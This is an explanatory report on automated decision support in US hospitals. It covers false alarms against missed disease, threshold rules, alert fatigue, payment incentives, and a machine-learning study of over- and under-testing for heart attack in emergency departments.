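# Automated decision support in US hospitals: trading false alarms against missed disease, who pays for each, and why hospitals resist some tools

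## Two kinds of diagnostic error and who pays for each

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or administrator a risk estimate, an alert or a recommendation about a patient. In US hospitals, most alerts reach staff through the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's patient-record software. These programs may estimate the chance that a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack, warn a nurse that an infection is turning dangerous, or mark a mammogram for a closer look. Staff use the output to decide whom to test, treat, admit or send home.

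Decision support programs all raise some false alarms about healthy patients and miss some ill ones. A hospital can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, but the two errors affect patients, hospitals and insurers differently. A false alarm may lead to an unnecessary scan that earns the hospital a fee, exposes the patient to radiation and leaves the insurer with most of the bill. A missed heart attack may kill the patient but cost the hospital relatively little. The best setting for patients may therefore not be the best one for the people who choose it or who decide whether to buy the software.

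### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at an emergency department with similar symptoms, and 20 of them have a dangerous illness. The prevalence, or share of patients who have the illness, is 2%. The software gives each patient a risk score and flags everyone above some threshold. Suppose it flags 18 of the 20 patients with the illness and 196 of the 980 without it. The 196 are false positives, or false alarms. The 2 ill patients it doesn't flag are false negatives, or missed cases.

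Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the software flags, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it leaves unflagged, here 784 out of 980, or 80%. A nurse looking at a flag wants to know the chance that this patient is ill. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Even with these rates of sensitivity and specificity, it is only 18 out of 214, or about 8%, so about eleven in twelve alarms are false.

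The positive predictive value is low mostly because the illness is rare. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 180 correct flags and 160 false ones, and this value would rise to 53%. A tool that performs well among very sick patients can therefore produce too many false alarms on a general ward, which is one reason for local validation, or checking the tool's accuracy on the hospital's own patients. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because, with only 20 of the 1,000 patients ill, software that never flagged anyone would classify 98% of them correctly and miss all 20.

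### Moving the threshold and improving the model

If the hospital raises the threshold so that only higher scores trigger a flag, sensitivity might fall to 70% and specificity rise to 95%. The software would then catch 14 of the ill patients, miss 6, and raise 49 false alarms, and the positive predictive value would climb to 22%. Compared with the lenient setting, the hospital would avoid 147 false alarms but miss 4 more cases. The software can't determine whether avoiding about 37 false alarms justifies each extra missed case.

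A better model that reached 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on the same patients would miss 2 cases and raise 49 false alarms. That is fewer false alarms than the lenient setting and fewer missed cases than the strict one. The difference between changing the threshold and improving the model is usually shown with a receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (the share of healthy patients flagged) at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the hospital along the curve, while better information raises the whole curve.

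The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the chance that a random ill patient scores higher than a random healthy one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Straight lines through the lenient and strict settings above give an area of about 0.90. That area is the same for both settings, although one produces four times as many false alarms as the other, so a buyer can learn little from a vendor's AUROC about how many alerts the staff will see.

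Comparisons between doctors and software can easily confuse a difference in threshold with a difference in information. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) explain how in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*. If two doctors judge patients equally well, but one works at the lenient setting and the other at the strict one, their average sensitivity is 80% and their average false positive rate is 12.5%. Both doctors are on the same curve of sensitivity against false positive rate, which bows upward between them, so software with the same information can exceed 80% sensitivity at that false positive rate. The software would appear to beat the average doctor, even though the two doctors differ only in how they weigh the errors.

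Such differences can be large. In the Chinese pre-pregnancy checkups that Feng and colleagues studied, doctors with at least 300 diagnoses had an average false positive rate of 24%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points; some called nearly every patient high-risk and some almost none. The researchers compared an algorithm with each doctor and judged it better than 46% of them. Replacing those doctors' decisions with the algorithm's raised the true positive rate by 46.6% and lowered the false positive rate by 10.1%. Moving along a single curve could not have improved both rates. The algorithm's AUROC was only slightly above 0.68. The comparison assumes that each doctor applies the same threshold to everybody, so it doesn't allow for doctors who have good reasons to be more cautious with particular patients.

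### The risk at which acting pays

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out in 1975 where the threshold belongs. Let *p* be the probability that a patient is ill. Let *C* be the cost of acting on a healthy patient and *B* the net benefit of acting on an ill one, after subtracting what the action itself costs. Acting then brings an expected benefit of *p* × *B* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. The benefit is larger whenever

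*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*).

In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) build the same rule from four costs, one for each combination of acting or not acting on an ill or a healthy patient. *B* is the extra cost of leaving an ill patient alone, and *C* is the extra cost of acting on a healthy one. The costs can include pain, worry and lost opportunities as well as money. They affect the answer only through the ratio of *B* to *C*.

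Suppose *C* is $500 and *B* is $50,000. The threshold is then 500 / 50,500, or about 1%. Testing a patient whose risk is below 1% is over-testing, and not testing one whose risk is above it is under-testing. These terms don't correspond exactly to false alarms and missed disease. If a patient flagged at 5% risk turns out to be healthy, the flag was a false alarm, but the test was still worth doing. The rule also requires the software's probabilities to be accurate, so that about one in a hundred patients scored at 1% is actually ill.

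A party might pay the full $500 for acting on a healthy patient but only $5,000 of the cost of a missed case, because the rest falls on the patient, the family or a later insurer. Its threshold would be 500 / 5,500, or about 9%. If only flagged patients receive the test, these figures give the following totals for the 1,000 patients.

| Policy | Missed cases | False alarms | Cost to all parties together | Cost to the party that bears $5,000 per missed case |
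|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No software, no tests | 20 | 0 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Strict threshold | 6 | 49 | $324,500 | $54,500 |
| Lenient threshold | 2 | 196 | $198,000 | $108,000 |
| Test everyone | 0 | 980 | $490,000 | $490,000 |

The lenient threshold is best for all parties combined, but the party with the smaller stake prefers the strict one. If the software came only with the lenient threshold, that party would do slightly better to refuse it, even though everyone in this example understands the software and accepts its accuracy. For every thousand patients, refusing would save that party $8,000 and cost everyone else $810,000.

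*C* can also be negative. For example, a doctor whom insurers pay per test may earn $100 on each unnecessary test, which makes the doctor's *C* minus $100. That doctor gains from testing any patient, however low the risk of disease, and would only lose money by using a tool that rules patients out.

Few hospitals can put a figure on all four costs, which Nixon and colleagues regard as the main reason the formula is little used outside teaching. They suggest working backwards from the probability *p* to how bad a missed case would have to be to justify acting. Acting is worthwhile only if a missed case is at least (1 − *p*) / *p* times as bad as a false alarm. For a healthy 40-year-old woman who has bacteria in her urine, no symptoms and a 6% chance of developing them, antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat is about 16 times as bad as treating needlessly, and they think it is not.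 By the same arithmetic, a hospital whose alert prompts action at a 5% risk is treating a missed case as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anybody there chose that number.

Patients may weigh the harms and benefits of treatment differently from their doctors. In *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), doubling the weight a patient gives to the harms of treatment doubles the threshold. The paper also adapts the rule to patients who already have a condition and face some later event, such as a second blood clot. For them, the threshold is the risk of harm from treatment divided by the share of events that treatment prevents. If a serious bleed and a clot were equally bad, a drug that caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of clots would be worth giving to patients whose risk of a clot was above 2.5%.

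The 1975 rule covers a single choice between acting and not acting. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for cases where a test is available. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat at once above the upper one. Much hospital software operates near the lower threshold, where the decision is whether to look further.

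### Radiation and missed disease

A false alarm often sends a patient for a scan. *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* projects that the 93 million computed tomography (CT) examinations US patients had in 2023 will cause about 103,000 cancers, roughly one per 900 examinations. For adults, the projection relies on risk estimates that come mainly from atomic bomb survivors and other populations exposed to radiation. McCollough and Millman (2025), in *CT scanning and questions about benefit versus risk*, object that such papers, and the alarmed coverage they attract, encourage patients to avoid scans that improve diagnosis and lower mortality.

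Even at face value, the projection offers only modest support for the strict threshold. If each of the 147 extra false alarms led to one average CT scan, the scans would be expected to cause about 0.16 cancers, probably many years later. The strict threshold would avoid those scans but miss 4 more cases of a dangerous illness now. The case for it is stronger when the illness is milder, the patient is a child, or an ambiguous scan leads to an unnecessary biopsy or catheter procedure.

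The harm from missed disease is harder to measure. ACEP Now's *An Incorrect Report on Emergency Department Diagnostic Errors* (2023), published for emergency physicians, disputes a federal estimate that nearly one emergency patient in 18 receives a wrong diagnosis and that about 250,000 die each year as a result. The objection is reasonable, because the overall error rate came from three studies in Canada, Spain and Switzerland with a total of 1,758 patients. Nobody has a good national count, so hospitals usually have to guess *B* in their calculations.

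### Alert fatigue

False alarms add to alert burden, which is the number of alerts staff must handle and the time and attention this takes. The time may be slight. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system where pop-up alerts fired 53,106 times a month on inpatient wards and took about 71 hours of staff effort in all, or under five seconds each. The greater danger is that staff stop reading the alerts. In the survey behind *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 76% of physicians found alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by their number and 55% admitted to dismissing them unread. When the researchers removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, prescribing did not change significantly.

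Alert fatigue is the tendency of clinicians to respond less as alerts pile up. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Clinicians might be overloaded by too many uninformative alerts, or they might become desensitized to any alert as it grows familiar. The evidence favored overload. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder, and acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily over time. The study compared clinicians with one another and did not assign alerts at random, so some of the difference in acceptance may reflect sicker patients. Earlier research is also divided.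 Acceptance of one alert, which recruited patients for a clinical trial, fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which is consistent with desensitization.

*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating override rates as a measure of inattention, since an override may reflect a duplicate message or a justified decision. At the lenient setting above, a perfect clinician would override 92% of the alarms. Patients are missed when staff cannot tell which 8% to act on. If they act on 60% of alerts at the lenient setting and 90% at the strict one, the lenient setting catches about 11 of the 20 ill patients and the strict one catches between 12 and 13, so the extra false alarms bring no gain in detection.

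### Three ways of paying for care

How much each kind of error costs a hospital depends on how insurers pay it. Under fee-for-service, the insurer pays for each test, visit or procedure "without regard to quality, outcomes, or efficiency", according to the *2025 APM Methodology Report* (2026) from AHIP, the health insurers' trade association. The Washington State Health Care Authority blames fee-for-service for potential overuse in its *2025 Paying for Value Survey results* (2025). Under a fixed payment per case, the hospital receives one sum for a stay, set by diagnosis, whatever staff do. Capitation is a fixed sum per enrolled person per period, whatever care that person uses.

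Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, uses all three. Its rates also influence what other insurers pay, according to *Hospital inpatient and outpatient services* (2026), a chapter by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment.

When a patient goes home from the emergency department, traditional Medicare treats the visit as outpatient care and pays the hospital mostly by the service. The patient usually owes 20%. An extra test does not always bring the hospital more money, though. According to MedPAC's *Outpatient Hospital Services Payment System* (2025), Medicare makes a single payment for two or more related CT scans in one visit, and for some visits it covers nearly all services with one payment.

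If the doctor admits the same patient, Medicare instead pays the hospital for the stay as a whole. MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2025) lists base rates for fiscal year 2026 of $6,753 for operating costs and $524 for capital, which Medicare adjusts for local wages and then for the patient's diagnosis group, one of 772. The payment reflects average national resource use rather than this patient's costs, according to *Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. It also covers related outpatient services from the three days before admission, so a scan in the emergency department can bring the hospital a fee if the patient goes home but nothing extra if the patient stays. Physicians bill Medicare separately in both cases, so a doctor may still earn a fee from a test on which the hospital loses money.

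Hospitals earn far more from an admission than from a scan. Based on MedPAC's 2024 totals, traditional Medicare and its patients paid about $17,000 per inpatient stay and a little over $1,000 per outpatient encounter. A false alarm that leads to an admission can therefore be profitable if the bed would otherwise be empty. Hospitals filled 71% of their beds on average in 2024, but one in twenty filled more than 90%, and a needless admission at those hospitals may displace a patient who would have brought in more money. Hospitals lost 12.1% on traditional Medicare patients overall that year, but an additional scan or stay could still be profitable because the building, the scanner and much of the staff are already there.

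Most Medicare patients get their coverage from private Medicare Advantage plans, which Medicare pays a fixed sum per person (capitation). MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) puts the average payment at $16,242 per person for 2026 and enrollment at 55% of eligible people in 2025. According to the report, the fixed sum gives plans a reason to cut unnecessary services and provide more preventive ones.

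### Who bears which cost

The table applies these rules to each party. The middle payment column covers a patient already in a hospital bed. The last column is for a hospital that belongs to a group that has accepted the fixed sum per person.

| Party and error | Fee-for-service | Fixed payment per case | Capitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient: false alarm | Radiation, needless procedures, worry; a share of each bill | Same bodily risks; usually one deductible, however many tests | Same bodily risks; charges depend on the plan |
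| Patient: missed case | Late treatment, disability or death; bills for later care | Same | Same |
| Clinician: false alarm | Time and attention; often a fee for the extra work | Time and attention; Medicare still pays doctors separately | Time and attention; no extra fee if the clinician shares in the fixed sum |
| Clinician: missed case | Possible lawsuit, distress, loss of reputation | Same | Same |
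| Hospital: false alarm | Staff time, often outweighed by payment for the test | Staff time and the test, with no added payment; lost revenue if beds are full | Full cost of the test and whatever follows |
| Hospital: missed case | Possible lawsuit; lost revenue from treatment not given, perhaps regained when the patient returns | Possible lawsuit; a longer stay at its own expense; possible penalties | Possible lawsuit; dearer care later, while the patient stays enrolled |
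| Insurer: false alarm | Each test and follow-up | Little beyond doctors' fees | Nothing until it next sets the rate |
| Insurer: missed case | Dearer care later, if the patient is still a member | Another stay, if the patient returns | Nothing until it next sets the rate |
| Public: false alarm | Higher premiums and taxes; longer waits | Longer waits; higher rates in later years | Longer waits |
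| Public: missed case | Lost work, disability benefits, care by relatives | Same | Same |

A hospital that receives a fixed payment may not bear the full cost of an illness its staff catch late. Most diagnosis groups have severity levels, and a complication that develops during the stay can move the patient into a better-paid one. Medicare counters this incentive with penalties. According to MedPAC, it cuts base operating payments by up to 3% for excess readmissions in six conditions, including heart attack and pneumonia, and takes 1% from the quarter of hospitals with the most preventable complications. Malpractice law adds a cost under every payment method, but only for missed cases that lead to a claim.

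Capitation changes a hospital's incentives only if the hospital receives the fixed payment. A Medicare Advantage plan may receive a fixed amount per member but still pay the hospital for each test or stay. The plan then has a reason to want fewer false alarms, but the hospital's incentives stay the same. The plan also doesn't always gain when doctors miss disease, because Medicare pays it more for members with more recorded diagnoses.

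AHIP's *2025 APM Infographic* places 55.1% of 2024 payments across all US insurers in categories that are mostly fee-for-service but also include case payments and capitation without quality terms. Less than 15% was for the care of a whole population or condition. A typical hospital thus treats patients under several payment methods at once, and the same false alarm can earn or lose it money depending on how the patient's insurer pays.

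## Testing for heart attack in emergency departments

Chest pain is one of the most common reasons for going to an emergency department, but most patients who have it are not having a heart attack, so doctors must choose which of them to send for expensive heart tests. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used a risk-prediction program to judge those choices at one leading US hospital. They concluded that doctors there tested many patients who had little to gain and overlooked others who needed a test. Five years after the study first appeared, the program's creators were still preparing to try it in a large health system, even though a program that reduced both errors should be easy to sell.

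### How doctors look for a blockage

A heart attack here means a new blockage in an artery that supplies the heart. If doctors suspect one even slightly, they order two simple tests. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test measures troponin, a protein that enters the blood when heart muscle dies. Both help doctors estimate the risk, but neither can confirm a blockage.

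In cardiac catheterization, a cardiologist threads an instrument into the arteries of the heart, injects dye and looks for a blockage on an X-ray. The cardiologist usually opens any blockage during the same procedure with a stent, a small metal tube, though some patients need bypass surgery instead. Many patients first have a stress test, in which exercise or a drug makes the heart work harder while staff watch for signs that its blood supply can't keep up. A stress test is cheaper and non-invasive, but a patient with a positive result still needs catheterization, which the test has delayed.

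Stress tests cost thousands of dollars and catheterizations tens of thousands, and patients often spend a night under observation. Catheterization also exposes the patient to a large dose of radiation and can cause kidney failure, a damaged artery or a stroke. But too little testing leaves blockages undiagnosed. Emergency departments missed between 2% and 11% of them before these tests became common.

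### Bad incentives and bad judgment

Mullainathan and Obermeyer start from a version of the threshold rule in which a test is useful only because it can lead to treatment. Let *b* be the true probability that a patient has a blockage, given everything the doctor can observe. A test costs *T*, and treatment costs *S* and brings a health gain worth *G* if the blockage is real. The test detects a share *s* of real blockages and wrongly finds one in a share *f* of patients who have none. The expected gain from testing is then *s* × *b* × *G*. The expected cost is *T*, plus *S* times the chance of a positive result. Testing is worthwhile for society when

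*b* > (*T* + *f* × *S*) / (*s* × *G* − (*s* − *f*) × *S*).

The doctor's rule differs in two ways. The doctor acts on a perceived risk *h*, which may not equal *b*, and also gets a private gain *ν* from each test, such as a fee. The doctor therefore tests when

*h* > (*T* − *ν* + *f* × *S*) / (*s* × *G* − (*s* − *f*) × *S*).

Suppose the test is perfect, costs $5,000 and leads to treatment worth $50,000 more than it costs. Testing is then worthwhile for society when a patient's risk is above 10%. A doctor who gains $2,500 from each test will test patients whose risk is above 5%. If this doctor judges risk correctly, they will test patients between 5% and 10%, for whom the test isn't worth its cost, but they will also test everyone above 10%. A private gain from testing can therefore explain over-testing but not under-testing.

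Doctors who misjudge risk can both test patients who don't need it and miss patients who do. A patient with dramatic chest pain may have a 2% risk of heart attack that the doctor judges to be 12%, while a patient with nausea has a 15% risk that the doctor judges to be 3%. The doctor would test the first patient and send the second home even if testing earned no fee.

The argument that both errors together show bad judgment assumes that *ν* is positive and the same for everyone. If some doctors gained from testing and others lost by it, or if one doctor's gain depended on the patient's insurer, a hospital's combined records could show both errors even if every doctor judged risk perfectly.

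### Low-risk patients who got tests

The data cover 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 patients between January 2010 and May 2015. Mullainathan and Obermeyer left out patients who were 80 or older or had a poor prognosis, such as from dementia or metastatic cancer. They trained the program on a random part of the data (two thirds according to the paper's introduction, 75% in its methods section) and checked its predictions on the rest.

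The program used 16,405 pieces of information available when the patient arrived, including past diagnoses, laboratory results and the main symptom. It estimated the chance that a test would lead to a stent or bypass surgery within ten days, the outcome the researchers counted as a positive result. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer and Mullainathan contrast this with the common practice of training programs on doctors' judgments, which teaches the programs to repeat doctors' mistakes.

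Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterization after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to treatment. Among the tested patients, about 1% of the tenth the program rated least risky went on to treatment, compared with 55% of the tenth it rated most risky. The researchers then estimated the cost of the hospital's testing per year of life saved.

| Tests | Cost per life-year |
|---|---:|
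| All tests | $89,714 |
| Lowest-risk fifth of tested patients | $1,352,466 |
| Second-lowest fifth | $318,603 |
| Highest-risk fifth | $46,017 |
| The 62.4% of tests that fail a limit of $150,000 | $265,114 |

At this hospital, 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per life-year, a common limit for worthwhile care, even though testing looks like reasonable value on average. The program could have identified these tests in advance.

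This is the strongest part of the study, because every patient in the table had a test and the researchers could see what happened afterward. Their cost estimates assume that timely treatment removes a quarter of the harm from a blockage, though they found similar results across a wide range of treatment effects. The estimates also give no value to a negative result that reassures a patient or helps a doctor later.

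### High-risk patients who got none

Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients whom the program placed in the highest-risk group. The other 61.7% have no test results, so the low testing rate alone doesn't show that doctors missed many heart attacks among them. Doctors may have had good reasons for not testing these patients. Baicker and Obermeyer, in *Overuse and Underuse of Health Care*, give the example of a high-risk patient with a bruise on the chest that explains the pain, which the doctor can see but the program has no record of.

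The program's predictions for untested patients are too high. Doctors found 266 positive results in the data kept for checking. If its predictions for untested high-risk patients were accurate, testing them would have found another 2,738, a number the researchers call implausibly large. They also built a version that used ECGs for patients who had one on file. Adding the ECG lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of patients, and for all of the highest-risk patients whom doctors had not tested. The main program had therefore overstated the risk of the patients it would recommend for extra tests.

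Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and heart attacks that doctors diagnosed late among untested patients over the next 30 days, rather than guessing what the tests would have shown. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2%. The rate was 1.1% among untested patients as a whole, but 15.6% in the highest-risk group and 6.8% in the next. The highest-risk group made up only 0.15% of untested patients, and the four groups with rates clearly above 2% together made up 6.9%.

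The doctors might have recognized the danger but judged these patients too frail for an invasive procedure. In that case they would still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and helps with the choice of drugs and monitoring. Yet 19.1% of the patients in the top risk category had neither a heart test nor an ECG, and 4.3% of those patients had an adverse event within 30 days. The untested high-risk patients were not especially old either, with an average age of 58.5, about the same as the tested patients.

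So doctors probably overlooked some patients who were in real danger. It is less clear whether a heart test would have saved them, because the count includes deaths from any cause, some of which a stent could not have prevented. But it also leaves out any heart attack treated in another health system.

One remedy for missing results is to collect them. MIT's *Economics and AI Join Forces to Expand Reach of Diagnostics* describes a related project on silent heart attacks, which go unnoticed when they happen. Researchers on that project are gathering new data on the people with the highest risk scores.

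### Comparing busy and quiet testing shifts

Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the hospital's shift schedule as a rough substitute for an experiment. Triage nurses, who assess patients on arrival, differ in what they notice and tell the doctor, so some shifts test more patients than others. Patients can't choose their shift. For each patient, they measured how often the shift tested its other patients, then compared outcomes across shifts, adjusting for the hour, day, week and year. Patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts were similar in age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease.

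Across all patients, more testing did not significantly improve health over the following year. But among the highest-risk patients, one-year mortality was 2.5 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest-testing ones, a reduction of 32%. (A later section of the paper reports 2.6 points, or 34%.) This benefit does not show up in the average because most patients are at low risk.

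The reduction in deaths is surprisingly large for the number of extra tests. In one example from the paper, a high-risk patient who arrived on a Monday evening had a 16.8% chance of being tested on the lowest-testing tenth of shifts and a 19.9% chance on the highest. If that gap were typical, four of every five extra tests would have to save a life to explain the reduction. Another way of grouping the shifts gives a wider gap, from 5.8% to 32.3%, which would mean about one life saved for every 11 extra tests, still a remarkably high rate.

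Staff on high-testing shifts may also have helped patients in other ways, such as by starting drugs sooner or watching them more closely. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that better care in general would have helped other patients too, and they found no such benefit. But staff who are more alert to heart trouble might give better heart care of every kind, which would mainly help patients at high risk of a heart attack.

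The researchers used differences in testing between shifts to estimate how many more patients should get tests. Their low estimate counts only the top risk group, where they found lower mortality on shifts that tested more. If every shift tested that group as often as the highest-testing quarter of shifts did, the group's testing rate would rise from 18.1% to 32.3%, and the hospital's total number of tests would rise by 15.6%. Their high estimate, a 99.5% increase in total tests, assumes that testing an untested patient is as worthwhile as testing a tested patient with the same predicted risk. The ECG results give good reason to doubt that assumption, so the low estimate is much more credible.

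Cutting 62.4% of current tests and adding 15.6% would reduce the hospital's total by 46.8%. The researchers calculate that the average cost per life-year would fall from $89,714 to $59,390.

### Could cautious and bold doctors explain the pattern?

Feng and colleagues used two equally skilled doctors to show that averaging people who use different thresholds can make them look worse than an algorithm. They add that a doctor's measured error rates may rest on only a few hundred cases, so bad luck can also place a good doctor below the algorithm's curve. Mullainathan and Obermeyer avoid the simplest form of the averaging mistake because they judge groups of patients by what happened to them, rather than plotting an average doctor against a curve. But they still combine the decisions of many doctors, so they could find both too much and too little testing even if each doctor made only one of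 those errors.

Staff on low-testing shifts cut tests by nearly the same proportion for low-risk and high-risk patients. They tested 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients on the lowest-testing quarter of shifts, 87% less than the 3.0% tested on the highest-testing quarter. For the highest-risk patients, the rate was 5.8%, 82% less than the 32.3% on the highest-testing quarter. If doctors differed only in caution, those on low-testing shifts would have dropped the least risky patients first and kept testing the most risky. The evidence is imperfect because two patients with the same predicted risk may look very different at the bedside, but the higher mortality on low-testing shifts suggests that some of the lost tests mattered.

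Doctors also seemed to use a simple model of risk when choosing whom to test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer built versions of their program with different numbers of variables. The version that best predicted whom doctors would test used 49, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Doctors weighted most of the 49 sensibly but gave too much weight to chest pain. Patients who reported it were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than others with the same predicted risk. More experienced doctors tested less and matched their tests to risk more closely.

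These findings all come from one elite academic hospital. The researchers repeated part of the analysis on 4.4 million emergency visits by traditional Medicare patients across the country. They classed 52.6% of the tests in those visits as over-testing, and estimated that the patients who should have been tested but weren't equaled at least 17.9% of the number tested. Hospitals that tested more did so at every level of risk. The national data make it less likely that the first hospital was a special case, but they lack ECGs, troponin results and shift times, so they can't confirm that extra tests save lives.

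### Why paying for fewer tests can backfire

Insurers and governments often respond to over-testing by making tests less profitable. In the model, this lowers *ν* and raises the doctor's threshold, so the doctor stops testing the patients with the lowest perceived risk *h*. These would be the least useful tests if *h* were accurate. But if the doctor perceives a patient's 15% risk as 6%, raising the threshold from 5% to 8% removes a test that the patient needed.

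Differences in testing between shifts suggest what a payment cut might do. Moving 1,000 of the highest-risk patients from the highest-testing quarter of shifts to the lowest would eliminate 265 tests, compared with 26 for 1,000 of the lowest-risk patients. Because there are far more low-risk patients, most of the savings would still come from useless tests, but some high-risk patients who went untested could die. These figures come from differences between groups of staff, and doctors facing a payment cut might choose more carefully whom to test, but the cut would give them no new information about which patients are at risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest "precision pricing", in which the payment for a test would depend on the patient's predicted risk.

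### What reallocation would do to hospital revenue

In *Health Data Platforms*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that even a hospital that cared only about profit would want their program. Under fee-for-service, the hospital could use it to find more high-risk patients, who tend to need lucrative procedures. Under capitation, the hospital could use it to stop paying for useless tests. But each hospital would want only the half of the program's recommendations that raises its own profit.

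Suppose insurers pay a hospital $3,000 for a test and another $20,000 if it leads to a stent or bypass surgery. The $20,000 is a little more than the average Medicare payment for an inpatient stay. Suppose also that 5% of the dropped tests and 30% of the added tests would lead to treatment. The 5% is roughly consistent with the dropped tests' cost per life-year. For every 100 tests the hospital now performs, its revenue would change as follows.

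| Change | Tests | Treatments | Revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drop low-value tests | −62.4 | −3.1 | −$250,000 |
| Add tests for high-risk patients | +15.6 | +4.7 | +$140,000 |
| Do both | −46.8 | +1.6 | −$110,000 |

The hospital now earns $592,000 from these 100 tests and the treatments that follow, so doing both would reduce that revenue by about 18%. It would still lose about $31,000 if 55% of the added tests led to treatment, which is the rate among the tenth of current tests that most often lead to treatment. To break even, it would need to earn about $26,000 per treatment at that rate, or about $90,000 at the 30% rate.

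Profit could fall by less than revenue, because the hospital would save the staff time and supplies that the dropped tests use. A hospital with a waiting list for its catheterization laboratory might even gain by filling the freed slots with patients who need stents. But some of the added treatments would bring in no extra revenue, since a patient whose heart attack was missed may return to the same hospital a few days later and get a stent then.

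A fee-for-service hospital with spare capacity would therefore earn the most by adding the new tests and keeping the old ones. Under capitation, the $110,000 becomes a saving if the health system's own costs are close to the payments assumed here. The system would save even more in the short run by dropping the low-value tests and adding none. Only a fixed payment per case clearly rewards both dropping the low-value tests and adding the new ones, because an extra test for an admitted patient brings in no more money, while a stent moves the patient into a better-paid diagnosis group. But many low-risk patients are never admitted, and Medicare usually treats a night of observation as outpatient care, which the hospital can bill for separately.

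### The risk that emergency doctors will accept

Dropping low-value tests also means sending more patients home without one, and many doctors say they would accept almost no risk of a missed case. In *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home*, Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues (2021) surveyed 509 clinicians at a 2018 emergency medicine conference. They asked what 30-day risk of a major cardiac event (such as death, a heart attack or a procedure to reopen an artery) clinicians would accept when sending a patient home without further investigation. Of those who answered, 47% would accept no more than 1 in 1,000, and some of them only 1 in 10,000. Only 29% chose 1% to 2%, the range the American College of Emergency Physicians endorsed later that year.

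The college's policy seems to have changed few minds. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What Is the Acceptable Miss Rate for a Major Adverse Cardiac Event*, put the same question to the conference's 2021 audience. Half of the 126 respondents chose 0.1% or less, and 31% chose 1% to 2%. Both surveys relied on volunteers, and fewer than half of the 2021 respondents worked in the United States. Doctors in an older survey at two Boston teaching hospitals were more tolerant, with a narrow majority setting the limit at 1% to 2% (MDedge, *Discharge Error Rate for Chest Pain*).

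A doctor who investigates every patient with a risk above 1 in 1,000 is treating a missed event as 999 times as bad as a needless investigation. With a threshold of 1%, the ratio is 99. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that patients for whom a test would cost $150,000 per life-year have an adverse event rate of at least 3.4% if untested. To follow a program that recommended tests only above that level, about half of the surveyed doctors would have to accept more than 30 times the risk they consider tolerable. Even the HEART score, a simple checklist that many emergency departments already use, is too lenient for these doctors. According to Samuels and colleagues, patients it rates as low-risk have a 0.8% to 1.7% chance of a major event.

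Some confusion about miss rates may come from the way people count them. Doctors often quote a historical rate of 2%, based on a study of 10,689 patients in 1993, which is the share of patients having a heart attack who were sent home. Weinstock and colleagues object that only 19 patients went home with a missed heart attack, or about 0.2% of everyone who came in with symptoms. A doctor who applies the 2% rate to all discharged patients will overestimate the danger tenfold.

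Fear of lawsuits probably makes doctors less willing to risk missing a heart attack. Missed heart attacks are a leading cause of malpractice claims against emergency physicians, whereas the harm from an unnecessary admission falls mostly on the patient. Weinstock and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 164 hospital patients suffers a preventable event that contributes to death. That figure covers all inpatients, many of them very ill, so the risk for a healthy person who stays one night is probably much lower.

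The surveys fit the over-testing in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's data, but they make it harder to explain the under-testing as a deliberate choice. Doctors who won't knowingly accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 would be unlikely to send home patients they knew had a 15.6% risk. They might well welcome a program that flagged patients they had overlooked but ignore it when it advised against a test.

### Is the obstacle money or data?

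Mullainathan and Obermeyer think a neglected obstacle, the shortage of usable clinical data, slows the spread of medical AI more than payment, regulation or stubborn doctors do. Their study took more than eight years. At the start, both were professors at the same university, but only one could see the records, because only one was also a hospital employee. Any analyst they wanted to use had to become a hospital employee too. The hospital had stored its ECGs as PDF images, so the researchers had to write software to turn them back into numbers.

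Hospitals that want to check a program on their own patients may face similar trouble. Some must pay a vendor a high fee for each image they retrieve from their own files, and others delete old data to save space. Mullainathan and Obermeyer disclose a financial interest in this argument. They co-founded and partly own Dandelion Health, which sells developers access to hospital data. They also worked on Nightingale Open Science, a nonprofit platform that offers data to researchers.

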